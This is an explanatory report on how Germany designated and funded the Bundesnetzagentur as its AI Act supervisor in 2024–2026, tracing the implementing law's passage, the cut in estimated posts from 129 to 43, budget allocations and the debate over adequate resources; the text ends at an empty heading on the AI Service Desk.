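# Germany's staffing and funding of the Bundesnetzagentur as AI Act supervisor, and its AI Service Desk, 2024–2025

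## Why did the Bundesnetzagentur become Germany's AI supervisor, and what must it do?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for artificial intelligence across the European Union. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, which are either AI built into products that already need safety checks or AI for listed uses such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure, policing and migration. It mostly requires transparency for some other systems, including chatbots and image generators. The European Commission supervises the general-purpose models behind many of these systems, and national authorities supervise most of the rest.

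National supervision follows the model of EU product safety law, where it is usually called market surveillance. A market surveillance authority checks products already on the market rather than approving each one before sale. If a product breaks the rules, the authority can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it, or impose a fine. The federal government's bill for the German implementing law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundesregierung, 2026), lists the ordinary methods: joint checks with customs, work with online platforms, anonymous test purchases, and test software or laboratories.

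Article 70 of the AI Act required each member state to name, by 2 August 2025, at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which authorises the organisations that test and certify high-risk systems. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the country's single point of contact. Governments must give these authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources, including enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product standards. The Act sets no minimum headcount, but each government had to report to the Commission by the same date, and must report every two years after that, on what money and staff the authorities have and whether these are adequate. In Germany, the digital ministry (BMDS) writes this report, not the Bundesnetzagentur.

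The duties for companies start in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on national authorities, general-purpose models and most penalties since 2 August 2025. Most of the rest was due to apply on 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. Under the proposal, they would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz* (Bergt, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that further parts of the Act would take effect in early August, but that important ones had been postponed. This gives national supervisors more time to prepare, since high-risk systems are likely to require most of the inspection work.

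### The path of the German law

Two governments worked on the German law. The economics and justice ministries of Olaf Scholz's government wrote the first ministry draft, the Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Klimaschutz und Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689*. It carries no date. Its cost figures rest on a finance ministry circular of 8 July 2024, and the file name of the copy at the University of Passau points to mid-January 2025, so the ministries probably finished it somewhere between the two. Scholz's coalition broke up in November 2024, before any such bill had reached parliament. Friedrich Merz's government took office in May 2025 and handed the file to the newly created digital ministry. From there the steps were:

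- 11 September 2025: the digital ministry dates its own draft and sends it out for consultation.
- 13 February 2026: the government sends its bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, and marks it as especially urgent.
- 9 March 2026: the bill goes to the Bundestag, the elected parliament, which holds its first debate on 20 March.
- 27 March 2026: the Bundesrat has the bill on its agenda for comment, with its committees' advice in the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026).
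- 10 June 2026: the Bundestag's digital committee recommends an amended text.
- 11 June 2026: the Bundestag passes it.
- 10 July 2026: the law is on the Bundesrat's agenda again, as a voting record of the Hamburger Senat (2026) shows, and the Bundesrat lets it through.
- 28 July 2026: the government publishes the law, which takes effect the next day.

Germany was 361 days late. Even the September 2025 draft came 40 days after the deadline, and the law took effect four days before the AI Act's general start date.

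For that year the Bundesnetzagentur could not open a case under the AI Act, demand documents or fine anybody, even though the bans already bound companies and the EU's rules on fines already applied. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it gained these powers on 29 July 2026. Until then it could only inform and advise, as its AI Service Desk had done since July 2025.

The committee left the bill's basic design unchanged. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, voted for the amended bill, the AfD and the Greens voted against, and the Left abstained. One amendment requires the government to review the new structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and again within three years. The second review must consider the authorities' own views on their funding,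 technology and staffing.

### What the agency must do

The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) is the final text and contains the KI-MIG, which assigns the tasks. Under the KI-MIG, the Bundesnetzagentur is the market surveillance authority for the AI Act unless the law names another body. The agency expects to monitor AI in radio equipment and in sensitive areas such as worker management, critical infrastructure and education. Within its areas, it also enforces the transparency duties and the bans. It may inspect systems remotely, for instance through a programming interface, and hire outsiders for technical work, but it cannot fine public bodies.

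A second task is supervising AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and elections, where it affects people's rights most directly. The AI Act requires the supervisor to be completely independent in these areas, so the KI-MIG sets up a separate AI market surveillance chamber inside the agency. Its three members are the agency's president and two vice-presidents. They decide by majority, take no instructions and report to the Bundestag every year. The chamber has its own office and borrows the agency's staff, who answer only to the chamber while they work for it. It does not review individual deployments, such as whether the police were properly authorised to use face recognition in a particular case.

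The third large task is running the coordination centre, which the first draft called KoKIVO. Its staff help other authorities with difficult decisions on request and work to get all of them to interpret the law the same way. The Bundestag's committee added training material and recommendations on how to test systems to the centre's tasks, and allowed for a standing committee of federal and state authorities.

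The remaining tasks are smaller, though each needs people:

- As single point of contact, the agency takes questions from the public, from other countries and from the Commission's AI Office, and passes them to the right authority.
- As central complaints office, it accepts complaints about any breach of the AI Act, keeps those in its own remit and forwards the others.
- It keeps a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, which the committee added in June 2026.
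- It must run at least one AI regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop and test systems under its guidance. Universities and research institutes get priority access alongside small companies.
- It supports innovation with general guidance, training, studies, events and work on technical standards.

The law also lets public bodies ask the agency whether a particular system counts as AI or as high-risk. The responsible ministry must first sign an agreement with the agency and provide the money and posts needed for this advice.

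The first ministry draft already contained nearly all of this: the default role, the chamber, the coordination centre, the contact point, the complaints office and the sandbox. The choice of the Bundesnetzagentur therefore survived a change of government largely intact. However, the KI-MIG omits two clauses from that draft, which obliged the state to give the coordination centre the staff, technology and money it needed, and to fund the sandbox sufficiently. The general duty in Article 70 still binds Germany, but the agency lost a domestic provision it could have cited in budget talks.

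### Who supervises the rest

| AI systems | Supervisor |
| --- | --- |
| Everything the law does not assign elsewhere | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Policing, migration, justice and elections, except use by state bodies | The independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur |
| AI directly tied to regulated financial business, such as banking and insurance | BaFin, the federal financial supervisor |
| AI in products under fully harmonised EU product law, such as toys, lifts and medical devices | The authorities that already check those products |
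| AI that public bodies of the German states offer or use | Authorities chosen by each state |
| AI in media services, for journalism or advertising | Authorities chosen by each state |

The Bundesnetzagentur calls this a "hybrid" approach, in which companies keep the supervisors they know. It was unclear who would supervise insurance brokers and some other financial intermediaries until the Bundestag's committee took them out of the special rule for financial supervisors. That change seems to return them to the Bundesnetzagentur. If the agency suspects that a federal tax or customs office's AI for tax matters breaks the rules, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can act. If the two do not agree by the deadline the agency sets, the case passes to the ministry, which is the office's superior.

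Of the exceptions, the one for state bodies affects the agency's workload most. State forces do most of Germany's policing, and the chamber has no authority over the AI systems they use. The first ministry draft had no such exception. It preserved the states' powers over press and broadcasting but otherwise kept the Bundesnetzagentur as the default supervisor, so the agency's job shrank between that draft and the law. It could grow again because the states may delegate their supervision to the agency.

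### Why this agency, and who objected

In its bill, the Bundesregierung discusses three alternatives. One was a single new authority for all AI systems, possibly founded by treaty between the federation and the states. The government rejected it mainly because it could not have finished the process within the legal deadline. That was a fair point in 2024, but by February 2026 the deadline had been missed by half a year, so the argument seems to come from an earlier draft.

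The government also rejected supervision by the states alone, because it held that companies need one uniform reading of the AI Act for legal certainty and cross-border business. It also wanted to combine digital supervision, and planned to make the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for the EU's Data Act and part of the Data Governance Act as well. The uniformity argument is sound within limits, but the government applied it only in part, since the sixteen states now choose supervisors for their own public bodies and for media. The Bundestag (2026) seems to have noticed this, as it passed a resolution with the law asking for the goal of a "one-stop shop" to be pursued further within the federal system.

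The third alternative was the contested one. For policing, migration, justice and elections, Article 74(8) of the AI Act lets a member state choose either its data protection authorities or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The government could have given this area to the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection, but it gave three reasons for not doing so. First, splitting responsibility would leave companies and public offices unsure whom to turn to. Second, data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation, so they might read the Act differently. Third, AI specialists are scarce, and several authorities would have to compete for them and each build up its own expertise, which the government called inefficient and uneconomic.

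In May 2024 the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, asked the legislature to make its members market surveillance authorities under the AI Act, citing their independence and their experience supervising digital systems. The text of Article 74(8) helps their case, since it mentions them by name and every other candidate only as a substitute. So does the design of the chamber. Its three members also run an agency whose AI work the digital ministry otherwise supervises, so their independence depends on which role they are acting in. The government considered making the whole agency independent or creating a fully independent department within it, but chose the chamber as the most practical option, modelled on the agency's existing ruling chambers.

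The argument about specialists is the strongest of the three, but it is weaker than it seems. The government made it only for the sensitive uses, where the alternative was a single federal commissioner. Across the whole law, BaFin, the product authorities and the state supervisors need the same scarce specialists, and the bill anticipates extra AI staff at several other federal bodies, including the data protection commissioner. The coordination centre is meant to ease the shortage by lending out expertise, but the government expects it to need outside experts at first, because in-house staff often have broad knowledge without depth in particular fields of AI.

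Business associations mostly welcomed the law. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom called it good news for companies because it settles who is responsible for what. In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, which represents technical inspection companies, welcomed the pooling of supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur and asked for a capable supervisory structure to follow quickly. The data protection authorities keep a supporting role. They assess the data protection side of the sandbox, and market surveillance authorities must involve them whenever a case touches their field.

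## How many posts and how much money did the drafts of the law foresee?

The estimated staffing need for the new supervisor fell from 129 posts in the first ministry draft to 43 in the government bill. Every German government bill includes an estimate of its cost to the state, and for a federal agency this estimate gives the number of posts needed. A post (Planstelle) is a permanent position that the federal budget authorises, and it may be vacant. The estimate reflects how much work the ministries expected the supervisor to have, but parliament grants posts and money only in the yearly budget.

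| | First ministry draft | September 2025 draft | Government bill, February 2026 | Bill as amended, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist posts | 99.7 | blank | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Support posts | 29.3 | blank | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| All posts | 129.0 | blank | 43.0 | 45.0 |
| Staff-related costs per year | €17.0m | blank | €6.2m | €6.6m |
| Other running costs per year | €1.4m | blank | €6.3m | €6.5m |
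| Total per year | €18.4m | blank | €12.5m | €13.1m |
| One-off costs | €2.0m | blank | €3.0m | €7.0m |

Specialist posts cover the AI Act work itself, and support posts cover personnel administration, IT, procurement and press work. Staff-related costs consist of pay, workplace costs and an overhead surcharge of about 29.4%, which pays for the support staff. The yearly figures for the first ministry draft apply from 2027, once all the posts exist.

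In the first ministry draft, Germany's economics and justice ministries spread their request for 129 posts over three years because the duties under the AI Act start in stages. They wanted 36.1 posts in 2025, another 67.0 in 2026 and the last 25.9 in 2027. The posts were to come from the economics ministry's departmental budget, but the ministries had not settled who would provide the money, and the draft still has the placeholder "x:y" for the split between them. Fees collected by the agency would go to the federal budget, not to the agency. The draft has no breakdown by task, so outsiders cannot check how the ministries calculated the figure of 99.7 specialists.

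The German government's September 2025 draft has a bracketed note in place of the figures. According to the note, the ministries were still negotiating the spending and how to finance it. The associations that commented on this draft therefore had no staffing figure to assess.

The Bundesregierung's bill contained numbers again. Compared with the first draft, posts fell by two thirds but yearly costs by only about a third, because other running costs rose from €1.4m to €6.3m. In the first draft, these other costs covered IT, software licences, research, networking and conferences. In the bill, €4.1m was for running the market surveillance IT system, training staff in AI, and networking, and €2.2m was for the AI regulatory sandbox. The one-off €3m, split into three yearly instalments, was for setting up the IT system.

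The bill does not list the cost of outside experts separately. Part of the sandbox money probably pays for them. The government assumes that the sandbox will offer only regulatory guidance, without computing power or data. It expects to revise the sandbox's costs as the agency builds its own expertise and needs fewer outside experts.

### What the Bundestag added

In June 2026, the Bundestag's digital committee gave the agency more tasks. For the budget committee, Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* that these require 2.0 more specialist posts, €362,000 a year in staff-related costs, €200,000 a year in other running costs and a one-off €4m. They do not assign the two posts to any one of the new tasks, which include the coordination centre's wider role, the supervision of brokers, the critical infrastructure register, clearer information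 on which authority is responsible and an easier complaints procedure.

The €4m is probably mostly for the register, which seems to be the only addition that needs a substantial new IT system. The money is due in instalments of €1m a year from 2027 to 2030. The number of support posts stayed at 9.8, although the overhead surcharge rose with the two new specialists.

The Greens wanted the Bundestag to go further and proposed a resolution in committee calling for enough posts and funds for the agency, quick recruitment once the law took effect, and a coordination centre with its own research budget. CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted it down. The AfD, by contrast, criticised the 43 posts and the €49m in yearly costs across all levels of government as a bureaucratic "Wasserkopf" (bloated head).

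### What the 43 posts are for

The federal government does not publish the number of posts per task for the Bundesnetzagentur, but the bill contains enough information to calculate it. The bill's estimate of compliance costs (Erfüllungsaufwand), the time and money needed to carry out a new law, lists the minutes per year that each authority needs for each task. For some other authorities, the bill gives both minutes and posts. The Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, for example, needs 480,000 minutes and five posts, or 96,000 minutes (1,600 hours) per post. The ratio is the same for the federal IT security office, the data protection commissioner and the security authorities' IT office.

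According to the bill, the Bundesnetzagentur needs 1,708,800 minutes a year for market surveillance. At 96,000 minutes per post, that is 17.8 posts. The table applies the same calculation to every task. The resulting post numbers are calculated from the bill and are not an official breakdown.

| Task of the Bundesnetzagentur | Minutes per year | Posts (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market surveillance, including the independent chamber | 1,708,800 | 17.8 |
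| Complaints | 552,960 | 5.8 |
| Tests of high-risk systems under real-world conditions | 552,000 | 5.8 |
| Coordination centre | 384,000 | 4.0 |
| AI regulatory sandbox | 319,680 | 3.3 |
| Innovation support | 184,320 | 1.9 |
| Single point of contact | 168,000 | 1.8 |
| Fines | 159,360 | 1.7 |
| Notification of testing bodies | 96,000 | 1.0 |
| Total (before rounding) | 4,125,120 | 43.0 |

The figures for each task add up to all 43 posts, not just the 33.2 specialist posts, so each seems to include a share of the support staff. Without that share, market surveillance comes to about 14 specialists.

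The coordination centre also looks under-resourced. With four posts, it is meant to help authorities that apply 20 EU product laws, covering products from toys to medical devices. The centre's entry in the compliance estimate includes no money for the outside experts the centre will need at first. Either the €4.1m under market surveillance covers these experts or the estimate has a gap.

Among the specialists, posts in the higher service, which normally requires a master's degree, fell from 54 to 23 between the drafts, while posts in the two grades below fell more steeply, from 45.7 to 10.2. The staff would therefore be smaller but more highly qualified on average, with fewer people for routine casework.

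### Other federal bodies and the states

The Bundesregierung estimates another 30.6 posts at four other federal bodies, at about €6.0m a year:

- The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) needs 13 posts, mainly for expert opinions and other help on cybersecurity.
- The Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector (ZITiS), which supports the police and other security authorities, needs eight posts to advise on AI in that field, plus €850,000 once for equipment.
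- The Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health needs five posts from 2027, to pass on warnings about non-compliant or risky systems to the Commission and other member states.
- The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection needs 4.6 posts for joint guidelines and for discussing difficult cases with the Bundesnetzagentur.

The bill gives no number of posts for BaFin, the financial supervisor, and refers instead to the separate rules under which BaFin recovers its costs. However, the minutes of work that BaFin estimated for market surveillance correspond to 19.6 posts at the same ratio. The Bundesnetzagentur, which supervises everything that the law does not assign elsewhere, gets 17.8. Each authority made its own estimate, so BaFin may have been more generous. Still, it is hard to see why AI in banking and insurance should need more inspectors than AI in hiring, education, critical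 infrastructure and border control combined.

Under the bill, the states and their municipalities would bear the largest cost, at €33.1m a year, compared with €15.9m for all federal bodies. About €26.8m of this is for market surveillance and €5.2m for cooperation between authorities. The government surveyed states that account for 76.5% of all state market surveillance and scaled up the result. At 96,000 minutes per post, the states' working time comes to roughly 230 posts, over five times the number for the Bundesnetzagentur.

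The government attributes the market surveillance costs mainly to state authorities that already check products and will now also check the AI inside them. The first ministry draft also provided for this, so most of the work was not transferred from the Bundesnetzagentur. The government's explanation does not cover supervision of the states' own AI systems, such as those their police forces use, so the states' actual costs may exceed €33.1m.

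### Why did the estimate fall?

Neither the cost chapter of the Bundesregierung's bill nor the two committee reports of June 2026 explain the cut or mention the earlier figure of 129. Possible explanations can therefore only be tested against the numbers.

One explanation is that the agency had less to do. The exception for state bodies' AI appeared only after the Bundesregierung's September 2025 draft. The government justified it by citing the constitution, under which a federal authority may not supervise state bodies. Some smaller tasks also moved to other authorities. Under the first draft, the Bundesnetzagentur would have approved all real-world tests of the listed high-risk uses, but under the bill each market surveillance authority approves those in its own field.

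This probably explains part of the cut, but not most of it. The agency lost 86 posts between the two versions. Even if all 30.6 posts at the four other federal bodies replaced posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, which is unlikely, 55 lost posts would still be unexplained. Supervising state bodies would then have to account for more posts than all the agency's remaining tasks together.

Automation is a weaker explanation. The government wants authorities to automate their processes with AI where this is feasible, safe and economical, and it expects some efficiency gains in the medium term, but it says the agency must first build up new expertise. The number of posts in the bill also stays the same every year from 2026 to 2029, whereas savings from automation should reduce it over time.

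The delay to the high-risk duties does not explain the lower number of posts either. It could justify fewer posts in 2026 and 2027, and the bill's 43 posts are close to the 36.1 that the first draft planned for its first year. But the first draft added posts as further duties began, while the bill adds none, even for 2028 and 2029.

The agency could also contract out some of the work it no longer has staff for. Other running costs rose by €4.9m a year, enough to pay for about 34 posts at the bill's average of about €145,000 per post. But a good part of that money goes on IT, so it must replace fewer than 34 posts.

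The remaining explanation is budget restraint, for which the evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. The September note shows that the ministries were bargaining over the figures and how to finance them. The new number is exactly a third of the old one: 129 divided by three is 43, and 99.7 divided by three is 33.2. A new task-by-task estimate of the work would produce exactly a third only by coincidence. It seems more likely that the ministries agreed on a ceiling and then distributed the posts beneath it, which would also explain why the grades did not shrink in the same proportion. Under the bill, as under the first draft, the ministries are expected to cover the extra need within their own budgets, with the money for the Bundesnetzagentur coming from the digital ministry's budget.

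### How firm are the figures?

The Bundesregierung admits in the bill that its estimate is highly uncertain, because the AI Act covers so many fields, the subject is complex and the market is growing fast. It says it may have to adjust the staffing later. Federal authorities found it hard to estimate their effort because they had no comparable earlier task. Most therefore entered a whole year's work as a single "case". The 5.8 posts for complaints, for instance, are not based on any published forecast of the number of complaints. The government argues that a figure per case would have given a false impression of precision.

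The estimate also leaves out work that the government attributes directly to the AI Act rather than to the German law, including much of the effort for sandboxes. The listed tasks already add up to 43 posts, so the agency seems to have none for this work.

The National Regulatory Control Council (Normenkontrollrat), an independent body that checks the cost estimates of federal bills, reviewed the version of 5 February 2026. In its opinion, which the Bundesregierung attached to the bill, the council called the estimate comprehensible and methodologically sound and raised no objection, but it did not examine whether 43 posts are enough. It considered the uncertainty unusually large and urged the Federal Statistical Office to measure the real costs soon. It also recommended reviewing how Germany organises market surveillance and data protection, to avoid fragmented and duplicate structures.

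The council's opinion puts the Bundesnetzagentur's one-off IT costs at about €5.5m, but the figure in the bill is €3m. The €3m must be right for this version, because the council's own total for all federal bodies is only about €4m, of which a little over €1m belongs to the other authorities. The €5.5m may be left over from an earlier draft. The council also puts the agency's yearly staff costs at about €4m, while the budget figure is €6.2m. These differ because compliance costs count working time at standard hourly rates, whereas the budget figure adds workplace costs and overheads.

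Any correction of the staffing will probably depend on the reviews of the law. The first ministry draft had no national review and relied on the one in the AI Act. In the bill, the government promised a review within three years, but only in the explanatory notes, which are not binding. The Bundestag's committee replaced this promise with the two reviews now in the law and required the government to report to parliament on both.

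If the duties for the listed high-risk uses start in December 2027, as the European Commission proposed, the first review will cover only about two months of the work that matters most for staffing. The second review, due by the end of July 2029, is the first that could cover a normal year. The Commission must report on the resources of national authorities by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

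## What did the federal budget provide, and was it enough?

The agency cannot hire on the basis of a bill's estimate, because money and posts come only from a separate law, the yearly Budget Act. The Bundestag attaches a plan to the Act that sets out each ministry's income, spending and permanent posts. The Act for 2026, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz über die Feststellung des Bundeshaushaltsplans für das Haushaltsjahr 2026* (2025), sets total spending at about €524.5bn. If a law gives the agency a task but the plan contains no posts for it, the agency must do the work with its existing staff.

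The timing made such a gap likely. The 2026 Budget Act dates from 22 December 2025, seven weeks before the government sent its AI bill to the Bundesrat. Parliament therefore settled the 2025 and 2026 budgets before it had seen the government's estimate of the agency's extra costs, even though the bill counts most of those costs from 2026.

### Who was to pay

The first ministry draft assigned the economics ministry to provide the posts but left open how the money would be split. The change of government complicated this, because in May 2025 Chancellor Merz put the digital ministry in charge of the substance of the agency's digital work (Fachaufsicht), while the economics ministry kept control of the agency as an organisation (Dienstaufsicht). The agency's budget chapter (0918) stayed in the economics ministry's section. The government described this arrangement on 2 February 2026 in its reply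 to questions from AfD members, *Zu den Aufsichts- und Kontrollmandaten der Bundesnetzagentur im Bereich der Digitalpolitik* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

The cost clause in the federal government's bill follows the same division. The money is to come from section 24, the digital ministry's budget, and the posts from the section of "the responsible ministry", which the clause does not name. This is probably the economics ministry, whose section (09) contains the agency's chapter. If so, it has to find posts for work that another ministry directs, which gives it little incentive to provide many.

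The bill uses the verb "ausgleichen" (to offset) for both money and posts, which in German budget language usually means that a ministry gets nothing extra from the finance ministry. Budgets in the coming years are to settle the details.

The Bundestag's budget committee kept this clause in June 2026. Schäfer and colleagues report that the committee found the amended bill compatible with the state of the federal finances, and that the parties split as they had in the digital committee. The committee also asked for an update of the government's multi-year financial plan, which guides later budgets but authorises no spending.

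### The budgets for 2025, 2026 and 2027

Germany had no budget for most of 2025. Scholz's coalition had collapsed without passing one, and Merz's government had to write a second draft. On 4 September 2025, the finance ministry was still sending the budget committee amendments to that draft (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, *Bereinigungsvorlage*, 2025).

Until a budget is in place, Article 111 of the constitution allows the government to keep existing institutions running, meet legal obligations and continue projects that an earlier budget approved. A new team for a task that no German law had yet assigned hardly fits any of these purposes. Neither a German law nor a budget therefore provided for the 36.1 posts that the first ministry draft proposed for 2025.

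The economics ministry had little room for new AI posts. *Information über die Entwicklung des Einzelplans 09* (Bundesrechnungshof, 2025), by the federal audit office, lists 10,307 posts for the ministry and its six agencies in 2024. The second draft budget for 2025 raised this to 10,313, and the draft for 2026 lowered it to 10,282. These are net figures, so the ministry may have moved posts to AI from elsewhere. But with only six extra posts overall in 2025, adding 36 for AI would have required cutting about 30 in other units. For 2026, the first ministry draft had planned another 67 posts, while the draft budget cut the ministry's total by 31.

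The AfD members, citing the draft budget for 2026, put the Bundesnetzagentur's own budget at €303m, €13m less than in 2025. Staff spending rose by €1m to €204m, an increase of about 0.5%, which even a small general pay rise would use up.

Neither figure is specific to the AI Act. The federal government replied that the changes in the 2026 budget mostly concerned other parts of the agency's work and did not affect its supervision of digital policy. This is the clearest official sign that the agency's 2026 budget chapter contained nothing extra for AI.

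The money could also have come from the digital ministry's new budget, section 24 of the federal budget. The government's draft for 2026 contained no amount for this section, and on 1 October 2025 the federal audit office's *Informationen über den beabsichtigten Einzelplan 24* still described it as planned. The Bundestag's budget committee then set it at €1.36bn, according to *Finanzielle Ergebnisse der Beratungen des Haushaltsentwurfs 2026 im Haushaltsausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages*. At that point, the government had not yet adopted the AI bill whose costs the section was supposed to cover.

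The 2027 budget is the first that the ministries could prepare with an agreed estimate. It is also the first for which the government's own draft includes a section for the digital ministry, as Bitkom (2026) noted when the cabinet took up the draft on 6 July 2026. Bitkom put the growth of the ministry's core budget at about 6%, which is roughly €80m if measured against the €1.36bn for 2026.

The Bundesnetzagentur's AI work would cost €13.1m a year under the amended bill, about a sixth of that increase. The digital ministry can clearly afford this, so the funding depends mainly on its priorities. New posts are harder to secure than money. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, told the Bundestag in September that the aim was not "more state" but a state that can do more (*Rede zum Haushaltsgesetz 2027*, 2026).

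### How many people worked on AI?

According to the federal government, the agency had 34.18 full-time equivalents working on supervision under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act combined on 1 January 2026. This is the nearest official figure for AI supervision staff, as the government gave no figure for AI alone and none for earlier years. A separate independent unit at the agency enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

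Most of the 34 probably worked on online platforms, where the agency already had enforcement powers. The government stressed that nobody had yet assigned the agency any tasks under the AI Act. For that reason, the government said, it could not yet tell which employees would do the AI work or what qualifications they would have, and the agency was not using outside consultants for it. The government did say that the agency had recruited the platform unit's staff from law, economics, IT, social science, communication and political science.

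The figure may also leave out some staff, because the AfD asked about supervision and control, which may not include answering questions at the AI Service Desk or preparing for the new law. The number of people working on AI in 2025 could therefore be higher or lower than the figure, but it was almost certainly well below the first ministry draft's target of 36.1 posts for AI alone. The agency had fewer than that for both laws combined at the end of the year.

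The agency's total staff gives another check:

| 1 January | Full-time equivalents | Change from previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2,717 | |
| 2023 | 2,780 | +63 |
| 2024 | 2,907 | +127 |
| 2025 | 3,002 | +95 |
| 2026 | 3,033 | +31 |

The agency grew by only 31 full-time equivalents during 2025, across energy, telecommunications, post, railways and digital policy. Even if all the growth had gone to AI, it would not have met the first year's target. The agency grew faster in 2024, but the AI Act only entered into force in August of that year, and the first ministry draft included no posts before 2025.

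The government did not say whether the people who worked on AI were new or reassigned, but reassignment is more likely. The budgets show no sign of new posts, and the agency seems to have organised the work as a project. Patrick Aurin presented the agency's plans to companies in September 2025 for a unit called "PG KI", which probably stands for Projektgruppe KI (AI project group). *AI-Act Einstieg in die nationale Umsetzung für KMUs* (Aurin, 2025) lists four kinds of preparation, all of which an existing agency can start with reassigned staff: using AI inside the agency, developing the AI Service Desk further, building market surveillance structures and working on technical standards.

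Germany's report to the European Commission on resources was due on 2 August 2025. At that time, no German law named the Bundesnetzagentur as AI Act supervisor, and no federal budget for 2025 was in force. The government could at most have described its plans for the agency's AI work and the staff preparing for it.

### The dispute over whether it is enough

While the ministries were negotiating over staff numbers, the agency was telling companies that staffing was a problem. On a slide about the future supervisory structure, Aurin named resources (both expertise and personnel) and a uniform interpretation of the AI Act as the two challenges. The slide covered the whole structure, including BaFin and the product authorities, so it was not a specific complaint about the Bundesnetzagentur's own budget.

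The agency's president, Klaus Müller, had a chance to address this at the Bundestag's hearing on 23 March 2026. The heads of the BSI and the data protection authority, which also need posts under the bill, also attended. The committee's report does not summarise the experts' statements and refers readers to the recording. When the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur quoted Müller describing the purpose of the new role and promising security and the protection of basic rights.

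In February 2026, the federal government responded to AfD members who had asked whether a smaller budget would weaken digital supervision. It said the agency would continue to do its job effectively by setting clear priorities, improving its processes and using AI. Asked whether the agency could fully carry out its digital mandates while the digital ministry was still being set up, the government answered only "Ja" ("yes"). The agency had no duties under the AI Act at the time, so these assurances are weak evidence that it can handle the duties it has now.

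Business associations want a well-equipped supervisor, mainly because they fear delays. Bitkom expects "a little more than 60" additional staff at the authorities and thinks they can manage only with lean structures, efficient processes and extensive use of AI. Its number matches the bill's figures if the agency's support posts are excluded, since 33.2 specialists at the Bundesnetzagentur and 30.6 posts at the other four federal bodies make 63.8.

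Bitkom worries specifically about certification. If the authorities are slow to recognise the bodies that test high-risk systems, companies cannot sell their products even when these comply with the rules. The Bundesnetzagentur handles only part of this work, and its share of the estimated staffing is about one post, so a single vacancy or long illness could hold up the whole process there.

Bitkom and the government largely agree on the remedy, since both count on AI to save work. AI may help sort complaints or check documents, but it is less useful for judging whether a hiring system discriminates. The agency also first needs people who can build and check such tools.

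The KI Bundesverband, the AI companies' association, worries more about how Germany divides the work. Its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026) criticises the bill for leaving supervision of AI in state bodies to sixteen sets of state authorities. In *Stellungnahme KI-VO* (2026), Robert Kilian, who represented the association at the hearing, welcomed the choice of the Bundesnetzagentur and argued that effective enforcement needs the same intensity of supervision everywhere. The division also affects resources, because each state needs its own experts. The government replies that the constitution bars federal supervision of state bodies.

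The association also considers the regulatory sandbox the main way for small companies without legal departments to test AI lawfully under real conditions. By the bill's estimate, the agency has little more than three posts for the sandbox, which is enough to guide a few projects at a time but not to serve small companies in general.

In the transcript *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, a speaker at the Science Media Center, which provides journalists with scientific expertise, said that some politicians want to keep authorities small so that they disturb companies less. The speaker called this fundamentally wrong, because a poorly funded authority can no longer give advice. The argument is a good one for the AI Act, because its duties apply whether or not anybody is available to explain them, and a company that gets no answer may drop a lawful product or sell an unlawful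 one.

Among the opposition parties in the Bundestag, the Greens considered the supervisory structures too weak and short of resources, and the Left called for enough staff and expertise at every authority involved, according to the digital committee's report. The AfD considered the new structure too large, but it also complained that the federal government refuses to compensate the states for their extra work. The government bases this refusal on Article 104a of the constitution, under which the federation and the states each pay for their own tasks. The governing CDU/CSU replied that the law pools expertise and uses existing structures instead of creating new bureaucracy.

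The majority did not promise more money. Its resolution asks for regular checks on how efficient, effective and practical the agency's advice is, using indicators the agency is to develop, all "within the available budget funds". The Greens' rejected resolution had also called for a yearly government report to parliament covering the authorities' resources. Instead, the digital committee will discuss with outside experts every six months how the law is being applied.

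A small team was probably enough for 2025 and most of 2026, since the agency could only inform and prepare. Supervising the high-risk duties will be harder. If the agency gets its new posts with the 2027 budget and the duties for the listed uses start in December 2027, it will have about eleven months to recruit and train specialists whom BaFin, the BSI and private companies also want.

The number of authorised posts also tends to exceed the number of people at work. On 1 October 2024, only 89% of posts in the economics ministry and its agencies were filled. At that rate, 45 posts would mean about 40 people. The Bundesrechnungshof warned that an authority with less than 90% of its posts filled may not be able to do its job properly, provided that its ministry calculated the need correctly. The rate at the Bundesnetzagentur may be higher, since the auditors named three other agencies, with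 80 to 84% of posts filled, as having especially many vacancies. But AI specialists are harder to recruit than most staff, and the estimate of 45 posts includes no reserve for vacancies.

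## What did the AI Service Desk offer, and what did it run on?

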